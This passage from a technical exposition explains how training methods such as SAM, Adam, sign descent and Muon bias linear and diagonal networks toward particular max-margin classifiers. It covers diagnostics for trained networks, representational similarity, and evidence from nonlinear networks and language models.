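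*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies both versions in the limit of small steps. With one layer, both converge to the Euclidean max-margin direction for almost every separable dataset, from any starting point and for any perturbation radius. This is plausible because the perturbation multiplies each point's coefficient $e^{-w\cdot z_i}$ by $e^{-\varepsilon\cdot z_i}$, which stays bounded, while the ratios of the support vectors' coefficients to those of other points grow without limit.

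#### The ℓ∞ version

The result changes in a diagonal network with two layers, even for the single point $z=(1,2)$. Let both layers start at the same positive vector $u(0)$. Every weight then has a negative gradient, so the perturbation subtracts $\rho$ from it. Up to a change of time scale,

$$\dot u_i=z_i\,(u_i-\rho).$$

A weight above $\rho$ grows and a weight below $\rho$ shrinks to zero. With $\rho=1$, the limits are as follows.

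| Start $u(0)$ | Gradient flow | $\ell_\infty$-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | direction (0, 1) | direction (0, 1) |
| (2, 0.5) | direction (0, 1) | direction (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | direction (0, 1) | $w\to(0,0)$, loss 0.69 |

In the second row SAM keeps only the weaker feature, and in the third it never learns to classify the point. Moon and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for one data point with distinct positive entries and any depth $L\ge2$. Among the coordinates that start above $\rho$, the one with the largest $z_i(u_i(0)-\rho)^{L-2}$ dominates. If no coordinate starts above $\rho$, $w$ converges to a finite point. At depth 3, for example, starting at $(0.5,0.5)$ leads to $w=(1,1)$, which classifies the point correctly but leaves a loss of 0.05.

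With three layers, SAM can also select the weaker feature when both coordinates start above $\rho$. From $(4,2.2)$, gradient flow tends to $(0,1)$ because $1\times4 < 2\times2.2$, whereas SAM tends to $(1,0)$ because $1\times3 > 2\times1.2$.

The same calculation works on the example dataset if the second and third coordinates start equal. From $u(0)=(2,1.5,1.5)$, a two-layer network trained by gradient flow keeps the direction $(16,9,9)$, while $\ell_\infty$-SAM with $\rho=1$ tends to $(4,1,1)$. The two directions give the new point $(1,-1,-1)$ opposite labels.

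#### The ℓ2 version

For $\ell_2$-SAM on two-layer diagonal networks, Moon and colleagues prove that the limit is the $\ell_1$ max-margin direction, as for gradient flow. The theorem covers almost every separable dataset and assumes equal starting layers, a loss that goes to zero and a classifier that converges in direction. The path there can be very different, however. On a single point, again up to a change of time scale, each coordinate of $w$ grows at the relative rate

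$$2z_i\left(1-\frac{\rho z_i}{N}\right),\qquad N=\sqrt{2\sum_i z_i^2u_i^2}\,.$$

When the weights are small, $N$ is small, and the term in brackets suppresses the largest entries of $z$ the most. For $z=(1,2)$ and $\rho=1$, the first coordinate grows faster than the second when $N$ is between 1 and 3, and both shrink when $N$ is below 1.

If every weight starts at 0.6, then $N\approx1.9$. At first the second coordinate of $w$ shrinks while the first grows. In our numerical integration, the first coordinate is nearly four times the second when the loss has fallen to about 0.03, and the second overtakes it only at a loss below $10^{-30}$. A proposition by Moon and colleagues guarantees that this run converges to $(0,1)$, but any practical run would stop with a classifier that relies mainly on the weaker feature. Under gradient flow from the same start, the second coordinate is larger throughout.

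Whether this happens depends on the starting size of the weights. If all the weights start below about $0.32\rho$, $w$ shrinks to zero and the loss does not approach zero. Above about $0.95\rho$, the second coordinate grows faster from the start. Moon and colleagues also found the early reliance on weaker features with several data points and in deeper diagonal networks. In heat maps of convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, faint and background pixels received more emphasis under $\ell_2$-SAM than under gradient descent, which is consistent with the theory but does not test its mechanism.

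### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. If we measure the length of a step with another norm, the fastest direction changes. Steepest descent in a norm moves along

$$\arg\min_{\|\Delta\|\le1}\;\Delta\cdot\nabla\mathcal L .$$

On one layer with separable data, steepest descent under a given norm converges to the direction with the largest margin when the weights are measured in that norm. For a single data point $z=(1,2)$ with label $+1$, the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms give classifiers in the directions $(1,2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ respectively.

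| Norm of the step | What each step changes | Limiting direction |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | all weights, in proportion to the gradient | (1, 2) |
| $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute entry | all weights by the same amount | (1, 1) |
| $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute entries | only the weight with the largest gradient | (0, 1) |

Steepest descent in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is sign descent, which uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Adam behaves similarly. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and this ratio is close to $\pm1$ when the gradient changes slowly.

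For a one-layer network with several classes and full-batch training, Fan and colleagues prove that sign descent and Adam both maximise the margin relative to the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix. With suitably decaying steps, the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ for sign descent and $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam, up to logarithmic factors. Plain gradient descent is much slower, at $1/\log t$. On the example dataset, the choice of optimiser does not change the solution, since $(1,1,1)$ has the largest margin in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

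Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, corresponds to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. It takes a running average of the gradient, with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^T$, and replaces it with $UV^T$, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. On one layer, exact Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin. If the only data point is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, gradient descent converges in direction to $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, while exact Muon converges in direction to the identity.

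### How these biases can disappear

Standard Adam adds a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, to its denominator to avoid division by zero. On separable data the gradients eventually fall far below this constant. The denominator is then the same for every weight, so Adam acts like gradient descent. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first approached the max-norm solution and later drifted towards the Euclidean one. They note that with the small constants used in practice, training would have to be unrealistically long to reach the Euclidean solution.

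Practical versions of Muon approximate $UV^T$ by dividing the gradient by its norm plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, then applying a polynomial five times. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that on one layer this leads to the Frobenius max-margin solution, the same as gradient descent. When the gradient is very small, the polynomial is almost linear, so the update is almost proportional to the gradient. With the default polynomial, this requires a gradient norm well below $2\times10^{-10}$. For logistic loss and data of norm 1, the theorem without momentum also requires a step size below about $8\times10^{-10}$. The theorem therefore gives little information about the solution Muon approaches at ordinary losses. The spectral bias returns if the number of polynomial iterations grows logarithmically during training and the constant added to the norm is chosen suitably.

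Mini-batches can change the result much sooner. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, train one layer with Adam on one data point at a time. Adam's denominator then averages the squares of the individual gradients, so its size can differ greatly from that of the full gradient. If all the entries of each data point have the same absolute value, as in $(2,2,2,-2)$, every weight has the same denominator and Adam no longer scales each weight separately. On such data, if the loss goes to zero and the steps decay suitably, the limit is the Euclidean max-margin direction instead of the $\ell_\infty$ one. On other data, the limit can differ from both. Signum, which takes the sign of a running average of the gradient, keeps the $\ell_\infty$ bias at any batch size if its average is long enough.

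*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) finds a similar role for momentum, a running average of gradients, in a one-layer model with several classes. Mini-batch steepest descent can fail to classify separable data without momentum. Adding it brings the margin close to the full-batch maximum, and the gap shrinks with larger batches or longer averages. Correcting each mini-batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the epoch recovers the exact full-batch solution, but more slowly.

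### Other optimisers with several layers

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent in any norm, for homogeneous networks and very small steps. Once the loss is below 1, a smoothed margin in the chosen norm never decreases. Every limit point of the weights' direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising that norm subject to $w\cdot z_i\ge1$.

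Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyse Adam and Muon themselves, with momentum, in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Both reach a stationary point of a margin-maximisation problem. The margin is measured relative to the largest absolute weight in the network for Adam without its stability constant, and relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer for exact Muon. These results assume full batches, decaying steps and weights that converge in direction with a positive margin. In experiments on handwritten digits with nonlinear two-layer networks, gradient descent, the sign-based methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin in their own norm.

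For a fully connected linear network with one output, a short calculation gives the classifiers that correspond to these stationary points. Let $a=W_L\cdots W_2$ and let $s$ be the combination of support vectors in the first-order conditions. Then the first layer's gradient is proportional to $a^Ts^T$.

- **Adam.** Wherever $a_js_k\neq0$, the first-layer weight must have the largest allowed size $m$ and the sign of $a_js_k$. Then $w_k=m\|a\|_1\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)$ where $s_k\neq0$, and $|w_k|$ is no larger elsewhere. These are the first-order conditions of the $\ell_\infty$ margin problem, which is convex.
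- **Muon.** The first layer must stretch $s$ by its largest singular value onto the direction of $a^T$. This makes $w=aW_1$ a positive multiple of $s$, so $w$ is the Euclidean max-margin vector.

Depth therefore leaves the limiting classifier unchanged for both optimisers, as it does for gradient descent. Muon reaches the same classifier as gradient descent, but can have different weights. For example, setting A copies the input and averages at the end. If we rescale its layers to equal spectral norms, the result is optimal for Muon. Its middle layer has full rank, whereas gradient descent would make every layer approach rank one.

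In diagonal networks of every depth, the smallest possible value of the largest weight also depends only on the largest entry of $w$. But *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) found that Adam recovered sparse classifiers better in deeper diagonal networks, which this margin does not explain. One possible reason is that training stops at a finite loss. Sign descent on the point $(1,2)$ raises all the positive weights at the same speed, so a coordinate that starts at $u_i(0)$ in every layer becomes $w_i=(u_i(0)+t)^L$. From $u(0)=(1,0.1)$, the direction of $w$ tends to $(1,1)$ at any depth. At a loss of $10^{-6}$, however, the first coordinate of $w$ is 2.2 times the second with two layers and about 130,000 times the second with ten.

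### Why Adam breaks the rotation argument

The loss favours no hidden direction, so rotating the hidden coordinates of the starting weights rotates the whole gradient descent run. The same holds for other optimisers if their update rotates with the gradient. Exact Muon and $\ell_2$-SAM both have this property. For Muon, this is because rotating $U\Sigma V^T$ rotates $UV^T$ in the same way. Sign-based updates lack this property. For example, the gradient $(1,0)$ has the sign vector $(1,0)$, but after a 45° rotation both entries of the gradient are positive, so its sign vector is $(1,1)$, which is longer than the original.

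The two-neuron network from the section on initialisation shows the consequence. On the example dataset it starts from

$$W_2(0)=\delta(\cos\theta,\sin\theta),\qquad W_1(0)=W_2(0)^T\hat g^T,\qquad \hat g=\tfrac1{\sqrt3}(1,1,1),$$

and gradient flow keeps the angle $\theta$ forever. Under sign descent with $\theta$ strictly between 0° and 90°, every weight is positive and grows at the same speed, so the direction of $W_2$ tends to 45°. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\theta=15°$, it has reached 43.7° when the loss is $10^{-6}$. The loss also falls at a different speed for each $\theta$, although all these starts compute the same map.

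The conservation law also depends on the optimiser. Jacobs and colleagues show that in a diagonal network, sign descent conserves the difference between the absolute values of two weights in the same chain, whereas gradient flow conserves the difference between their squares. They report that sign descent has no such law for general products of matrices, so the proof that layers align does not carry over.

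Adam and sign descent still commute with reordering the hidden neurons or flipping their signs. If a two-layer network starts from independent Gaussian weights and meets the conditions of Gronich and Vardi's theorem, the first-order conditions imply that all the last-layer weights that do not vanish relative to the rest have the same size in the limit. If none of the $h$ neurons vanishes, the direction of the last layer has entries $\pm1/\sqrt h$, and every pattern of signs is equally likely. Gradient descent instead spreads this direction uniformly over the sphere, so its entries vary in size. The cosine between two independent runs has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt h$ in both cases, so the choice of optimiser does not change how similar two runs are on average.

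## Reading and checking a trained network

Anyone who has the weights of a trained network can check the predictions with a few lines of code. If the weights don't match a prediction, it is harder to tell whether the prediction is wrong or the run was too short, because networks get close to many of the predicted limits only when the loss is far lower than ordinary training reaches.

### What to compute

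Two of the checks below require a saved copy of the starting weights. All of them are for a fully connected network with one output and are computed at several points during training.

1. The end-to-end map $w$, its direction $w/\|w\|$, and the angle between $w$ and the max-margin vector $\hat w$.
2. The margin, which is the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ divided by $\|w\|$.
3. The ratio $\|W_k\|_2/\|W_k\|_F$ for each layer, which is 1 for a rank-one layer.
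4. The match $|q_{k+1}\cdot p_k|$ between the leading output direction $p_k$ of each layer and the leading input direction $q_{k+1}$ of the next.
5. The imbalance matrices $\Delta_k$, compared with their starting values.

The first item needs a solver for the hard-margin support vector machine, with no intercept and with the inputs exactly as the network receives them. Without a solver, we can still bound the best possible margin $\gamma$. Let $\pi_i=e^{-w\cdot z_i}/\mathcal L$ be the share of the exponential loss that comes from point $i$. These shares add up to 1, so for any unit vector $u$,

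$$\min_i u\cdot z_i\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i\,u\cdot z_i\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_i\pi_iz_i\Big\| .$$

The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on $\gamma$, and the network's margin is a lower bound. If the two are equal, the classifier is the max-margin one. For $w=(3,0,0)$ on the example dataset, the margin is 1 and the upper bound is 1.73.

A single score can also combine the checks on the classifier and the layers. In their alignment paper, Ji and Telgarsky show that the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms tends to $\gamma$, so dividing this quotient by $\gamma$ gives a score that tends to 1. The score stays below 1 if the classifier has the wrong direction or if the layers' norms include components that later layers remove.

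The next table gives these readings for two runs from the section on finite losses. Both runs train a two-layer network with three hidden neurons on the example dataset, starting from $W_2=0$ and $W_1=\alpha\,\mathrm{diag}(3,1,1)$. The layer angle is the angle between $p_1$ and $q_2$.

| $\alpha$ | Loss | Angle to $\hat w$ | Margin (best 1.73) | $\Vert W_1\Vert_2/\Vert W_1\Vert_F$ | Layer angle | Score |
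|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ | 40.3° | 1.32 | 0.907 | 21.1° | 0.65 |
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | 31.4° | 1.48 | 0.921 | 13.8° | 0.77 |
| 1 | $10^{-12}$ | 24.7° | 1.57 | 0.940 | 8.7° | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-2}$ | 6.4° | 1.72 | 0.995 | 0.6° | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 3.9° | 1.73 | 0.998 | 0.2° | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-12}$ | 2.8° | 1.73 | 0.999 | 0.1° | 1.00 |

In both runs, $\Delta_1$ stays at $-\alpha^2\,\mathrm{diag}(9,1,1)$. A good margin doesn't prove that the classifier's direction is right. With $\alpha=1$ and a loss of $10^{-6}$, the classifier has 85% of the best margin but is 31° away from the right direction.

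### Plot against the logarithm of the loss

The number of training steps is a poor horizontal axis for plots. Plain gradient descent needs about a million times as many steps to reduce the loss $\mathcal L$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ as to reach $10^{-6}$, so every curve looks flat. In their 2020 experiments, Ji and Telgarsky instead plotted margins against $\log(n/\mathcal L)$, where $n$ is the number of data points. This removes most of the effect of the step size and prevents a rapidly shrinking step size from making a run look converged.

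The same axis helps distinguish slow convergence to $\hat w$ from convergence to a different limit. In the two-layer runs above, the angle to $\hat w$ eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\mathcal L)}$, which is a straight line of slope $-\tfrac12$ when both axes are logarithmic. The run with $\alpha=0.1$ follows this rule to within 1% between losses of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$. If the angle levels off instead, the run is probably converging to a different limit.

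### Loss-normalised gradient descent

To reach such losses in reasonable time, divide the step size by the current loss:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\beta}{\mathcal L(\theta)}\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta).$$

Loss-normalised descent is gradient descent on the logarithm of the loss, since $\nabla\mathcal L/\mathcal L$ is the gradient of $\log\mathcal L$. In the limit of small steps, it follows the same path as gradient flow on the loss, but faster. On the example dataset, a single layer that starts at zero reaches a loss of $10^{-12}$ after about $3\times10^{11}$ units of time under ordinary gradient flow, and after 95 steps of loss-normalised descent with $\beta=0.1$.

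The larger steps are safe because the loss surface flattens as the loss falls. Lyu and Li note that once a homogeneous network classifies every training point correctly, the sharpness is at most the loss times a polynomial in the norm of the weights. The polynomial still matters in a deep network, so they adjust $\beta$ during training. They start $\beta$ at 0.1 and run one pass through the data. If the loss has fallen, they multiply $\beta$ by about 1.15 and go on to the next pass. Otherwise they divide it by about 1.07 and run the pass again.

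For one layer, theory confirms that normalised steps improve on the $1/\log t$ rate of plain gradient descent. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that with normalised steps of length $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the shortfall in margin shrinks at least as fast as $(\log t)/\sqrt t$. Later analyses, listed in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, improve this rate to $1/t$, and to $(\log t)/t^2$ for accelerated methods.

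Computers cannot store a loss of $10^{-800}$ as an ordinary number. A linear network with the exponential loss doesn't need to, because the normalised gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\mathcal L(w)}=-\sum_i\pi_iz_i ,$$

and the shares $\pi_i$ depend only on differences between the values $w\cdot z_i$. Subtract the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ from all of them before exponentiating, and no tiny number matters. For nonlinear networks, Lyu and Li keep the logarithm of the loss from the previous pass and compute the current loss relative to it. When every score gap in a batch exceeds 30, they also replace $\log(1+x)$ by $x$, which avoids the rounding that stops standard code.

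Finite steps make $\Delta_k$ drift. In ordinary training the drift fades as the loss falls, but here it can continue because the growing step size compensates for the shrinking gradient. Most of the drift cancels when the layers are aligned and have nearly equal norms. One can check the rest by repeating the run with half the value of $\beta$. The drift between two given losses should roughly halve, since each step contributes a quarter as much and there are twice as many steps.

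### When a prediction fails

The following table lists the likely causes of the most common failures.

| Reading | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss stalls near 1 (exponential) or 0.69 (logistic) | The run is near a saddle where $w=0$ | $\Vert w\Vert$ is close to zero |
| Loss stalls at another positive value | No separator exists, or the training objective has a penalty or smoothed labels | A single layer without the penalty stalls too, or doesn't |
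| Loss or gradient is exactly zero | Rounding | In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ is above about 17 |
| Low ratio, small drift in $\Delta_k$ | The starting weights were too large | Start ten times smaller |
| Low ratio, large drift in $\Delta_k$ | Large steps, a different optimiser, or shared or missing weights | Use plain gradient descent with smaller steps |
| Angle to $\hat w$ still falling against $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ | The run is too short | Continue with loss-normalised steps |
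| Angle to $\hat w$ levels off | Training solves a different margin problem, or the reference is wrong | Compare $w$ with the solutions for other norms |

The first two rows rest on a theorem from the section on solution sets. On separable data, training a fully connected network with one output can come to rest at finite weights only if the network computes the zero map. A stall at a loss other than the zero map's therefore means that the data or the objective differs from what the theory assumes. Restarting with $W_1=0$ and later layers whose product is not zero lets training escape the saddle.

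When alignment is low, a sharper test is to compare $\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2$ with its upper bound $D$ from Ji and Telgarsky's alignment lemma. In the run with $\alpha=1$, $D$ is 20 and the difference is 2.7 at a loss of $10^{-6}$. The ratio of 0.921 is therefore consistent with the theory, and the layer has not yet grown enough for closer alignment. A difference greater than $D$ would mean that the conservation law had failed. Weight decay can hide such a failure because it makes every $\Delta_k$ decay like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which improves alignment independently of growth.

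When the trained network's direction doesn't match the reference solution, the reference is the first thing to check. Software for support vector machines often adds an unpenalised intercept or allows some points to violate the margin, and either can change the solution. The architecture and the optimiser are the next things to check, since a diagonal network can settle on an $\ell_{2/L}$ solution and Adam can approach the $\ell_\infty$ one.

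It also helps to include runs in which the theory predicts a different result. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) uses the max-margin bias as an example of a theoretical idea with a measurable signature, and recommends testing such ideas with controls and boundary cases. One easy control is a three-layer diagonal network that starts with every layer at $\alpha(2,1,1)$, which should end 54.7° from the max-margin direction on the example dataset. Another is to rotate the hidden coordinates of the starting weights. Gradient descent should then produce the same $w$ at every step as it did without the rotation, up to rounding, while Adam generally should not.

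### What two runs have in common

Suppose gradient descent trains two fully connected networks, each with one output, on the same separable data from different starting weights, and both losses go to zero. In the limit, the two networks have the same direction of $w$ and the same margin, and they give the same label to every input that is not exactly on the boundary. In both networks, every layer also has rank one and aligns with the layers next to it. This holds even if the networks have different widths or depths.

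The two runs can differ in their hidden directions $v_j$, in which neurons carry the output, and in their imbalance matrices. At any finite loss, $w$ can differ too, as it does between the two runs in the first table. Comparing weights entry by entry therefore gives almost no evidence about whether two networks have learned the same classifier.

### Similarities between hidden outputs

Researchers often compare networks by the similarities between their hidden outputs. Let $h_i$ be the output of a hidden layer on input $x_i$. The similarity matrix contains the dot product $h_i\cdot h_k$ for every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden coordinates does not change this matrix.

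Once the layers have aligned and have equal norms $c$, the output of layer $j$ on $x_i$ is $c^j(v_0\cdot x_i)\,v_j$. Since $v_j$ has length 1,

$$h_i\cdot h_k=c^{2j}\,(v_0\cdot x_i)(v_0\cdot x_k).$$

The hidden direction has dropped out. Apart from the scale $c^{2j}$, the similarity matrix depends only on the classifier and the inputs, and it is the same in every hidden layer. On the example dataset, $v_0\cdot x_1=\sqrt3$ and $v_0\cdot x_2=-\sqrt3$, so the matrix is

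$$3c^{2j}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two networks whose hidden directions are perpendicular still share this matrix. But we learn little new from this, because any two aligned networks with the same classifier must share it.

The cosine between the hidden outputs for $x_1$ and $x_2$ should tend to $-1$, so its distance from $-1$ is another measure of alignment. In both runs of the first table, the cosine starts at $-0.69$. When the loss is $10^{-6}$, it is $-0.88$ for $\alpha=1$ and $-0.998$ for $\alpha=0.1$.

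### Four classes of solution under squared loss

Networks that have not aligned can compute the same map but have very different similarity matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse this for two-layer linear networks with squared loss in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They divide the weights that minimise the loss into four partly overlapping classes and ask which classes have only one possible similarity matrix. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, so the columns of $W_1X$ are the hidden outputs.

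| Class | What its weights minimise among all optimal weights | Similarity matrix on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing further | depends on the weights |
| Least-squares | $\Vert W_2W_1\Vert_F^2$ | depends on the weights |
| Minimum representation norm | $\Vert W_1X\Vert_F^2+\Vert W_2\Vert_F^2$ | fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | $\Vert W_1\Vert_F^2+\Vert W_2\Vert_F^2$ | fixed by the data |

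In the first two classes, the first layer can carry information that the second layer discards or cancels, so the hidden outputs are almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose hidden outputs, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. In the last two classes, the hidden outputs are unique up to a rotation or reflection.

In simulated random walks through weights that all compute the same function, the correlation between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably in the least-squares class but stayed constant within either minimum-norm class. A linear decoder trained on the hidden outputs at the start of a walk soon stopped working, although the network's output had not changed.

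#### Input noise and weight noise

Braun and colleagues then ask which kinds of robustness would favour the last two classes. If we add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input entry, the expected loss rises by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$. This increase depends only on the map $W_2W_1$, so robustness to input noise selects the least-squares class but doesn't determine the similarities. Good performance on a second dataset doesn't determine them either.

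Robustness to noise in the weights, however, does determine the similarities between hidden representations. The hidden outputs multiply any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise variances, the expected loss therefore increases with $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, which is smallest in the minimum representation-norm class.

We can see both effects by fitting the two points of the example dataset with targets $+1$ and $-1$.

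| Example network | Class | $\Vert w\Vert^2$ (input noise) | $\Vert W_1X\Vert_F^2+\Vert W_2\Vert^2$ (weight noise) | Cosine of hidden outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input, then applies $(1,0,0)$ | General | 1 | 11 | −0.2 |
| Copies the input, then applies $\hat w$ | Least-squares | 0.33 | 10.33 | −0.2 |
| Rank-one layers of equal norm | Minimum weight norm | 0.33 | 4.04 | −1 |
| Rank-one layers with a smaller $W_1$ | Minimum representation norm | 0.33 | 2.83 | −1 |

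The last three networks compute exactly the same map.

#### What carries over to separable data

The separation between map and representation still holds fully, because it follows from how matrices multiply and does not depend on the loss. Braun and colleagues do not address how training finds a solution, but for separable data the answer is known. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a fully connected network with one output converges in direction to least-norm weights. These are the minimum weight-norm class for the max-margin map, so the representational similarities become fixed without any noise or penalty.

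Squared loss and the exponential loss need not produce the same classifier. On the two-point dataset, squared loss with targets $\pm1$ and the exponential loss lead to the same direction, because both points are support vectors. If we add the point $x_3=(5,0,0)$ with label $+1$, the only exact fit to the targets is $(1,2,2)/5$, while the exponential loss still leads to the direction $(1,1,1)$. Under the exponential loss, the hidden output for $x_3$ is $5/3$ times as long as those for the other two points, whereas under squared loss all three have equal length.

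The roles of input noise and weight noise also change. Input noise affects a classifier through $\|w\|/(w\cdot z_i)$, which scaling up $w$ does not reduce. The max-margin classifier minimises this ratio for the worst-placed point, so robustness to input noise favours that classifier, but not any particular set of weights that produces it. Weight noise of a fixed size becomes negligible as the weights grow, so it gives less reason to prefer one representation over another.

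### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Most practical networks have nonlinear layers, and only some of the predictions have counterparts for such networks. For example, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) restates the guarantee of a stationary point for two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

#### A stationary point that is not a local optimum

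In a fully connected linear network with one output, that stationary point is always a global optimum. Vardi and colleagues proved that adding ReLU units can break this guarantee. Their network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and it trains on

$$x_1=(1,\tfrac14),\qquad x_2=(-1,\tfrac14),$$

both with label $+1$. Suppose that at the start the first neuron is active on both points and has a positive outgoing weight, while the second is inactive on both. The second neuron has zero gradient, so it never changes. The first has to classify both points alone. Scaled so that both outputs equal 1, it ends with incoming weights $(0,2)$ and outgoing weight 2, for a total squared norm of 8.

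Two neurons, each fitting one point, would have a total squared norm of only 3.88. Suppose the first neuron is tilted slightly towards $x_2$, which reduces its output on $x_1$ by $2\delta$, and the second neuron makes up the lost output. The total squared norm then falls by about $4.1\delta$ while both outputs stay at 1, so the limit is not even a local optimum.

The bad start has positive probability, but it occurs in about 0.6% of runs on this dataset with two neurons and randomly oriented weights. That figure includes runs where either neuron is the inactive one. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that failures are common.

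Vardi and colleagues also looked for conditions that would restore the guarantee. If every hidden neuron has nonzero weights in the limit and receives a nonzero input from every training point, the limit of a two-layer network without shared weights is a local optimum, though possibly not a global one. The condition on the weights is not enough by itself.

#### Margins during long training

Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network without most of its bias terms on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used loss-normalised steps to train far beyond the usual stopping point, and measured the margin as the smallest score gap divided by the product of the layer norms.

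| Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-10}$ | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| $10^{-20}$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| $10^{-120}$ | $4.6\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| $10^{-882}$ | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew about twentyfold after the network had fitted every training image, as the theory suggests. It more than doubled between the last two rows, so there is no sign that it is near its limit, even at a loss of $10^{-882}$. Test accuracy did not improve, although the later networks generally withstood larger deliberate changes to the images. With a constant step size, the margin had reached only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after the same 10,000 passes through the data. The margin also grew in a larger network trained on CIFAR10.

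In Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 experiments, the margins of individual images settled in AlexNet, DenseNet and a ResNet. The outputs of DenseNet and ResNet are not homogeneous in the weights, so there is no natural norm to divide the margins by, and Ji and Telgarsky divided all the margins by their median instead. The plots therefore show only that the margins settle relative to one another, which is what directional convergence implies.

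#### Alignment between layers

Ji and Telgarsky (2018) ran the earliest test of alignment in a nonlinear network. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 and measured $\|W_k\|_2/\|W_k\|_F$ in its last three layers, which are fully connected. The ratios ended far above the minimum values for matrices of these shapes, which are 0.031, 0.016 and 0.32. The minimum is a weak baseline for the first two of these layers, since random matrices of the same shapes have ratios of about 0.047 and 0.031. The result shows that a few directions came to carry much of the norm. Ji and Telgarsky call this a reduced form of alignment, and the ratio cannot show whether the leading directions of adjacent layers match.

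*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested for that match directly in larger networks of several architectures, including a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It compared the singular vectors of neighbouring layers and found little of it. The layers started out unaligned, and a weak match in the top directions appeared early in training and then faded. The transformer also showed a pattern linked to its query and key matrices, which multiply each other with no nonlinearity in between, as the layers of a linear network do.

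*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) applied a similar test to the language models OLMo and Llama. It measured how much the 64 leading output directions of each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input, overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next layer's Jacobian. With the full Jacobians, these directions overlapped about as much as random directions would at every stage of training. For the layers' own computations, OLMo developed some overlap at middle depths, but Llama's overlap stayed at 1.2 times the random level.

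These results are consistent with the theorems, because language models have many outputs and nonlinear layers, and their training loss stays well above zero, so they never enter the late phase in which growing weights force linear layers to align. But the results mean we should not assume alignment in a large network without measuring it.

Alignment could also arise without balanced weights. Haas and colleagues fix which ReLU units are active, so that the network becomes a product of linear maps with some entries masked. They prove that if the leading singular values in such a product are far enough apart, the singular vectors must align. Their experiments also keep the active units fixed, so they don't show that this happens in ordinary training.

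#### Hidden outputs

Braun and colleagues extended their comparison to a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST from small starting weights. They adjusted the trained weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. A nonlinear network can therefore also make the same predictions with very different hidden activations.

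The robustness experiments changed trained networks in four ways that preserve the output on the training data: rescaling neurons, duplicating them, adding neurons with no outgoing weight, and adding first-layer weights that respond only to input directions absent from the data. Only the last made the networks more sensitive to input noise. The other three made them more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication did so least because the noise in the copies partly averages out. This division matches the linear theory, but the four changes may not cover every way a ReLU network can preserve its output.
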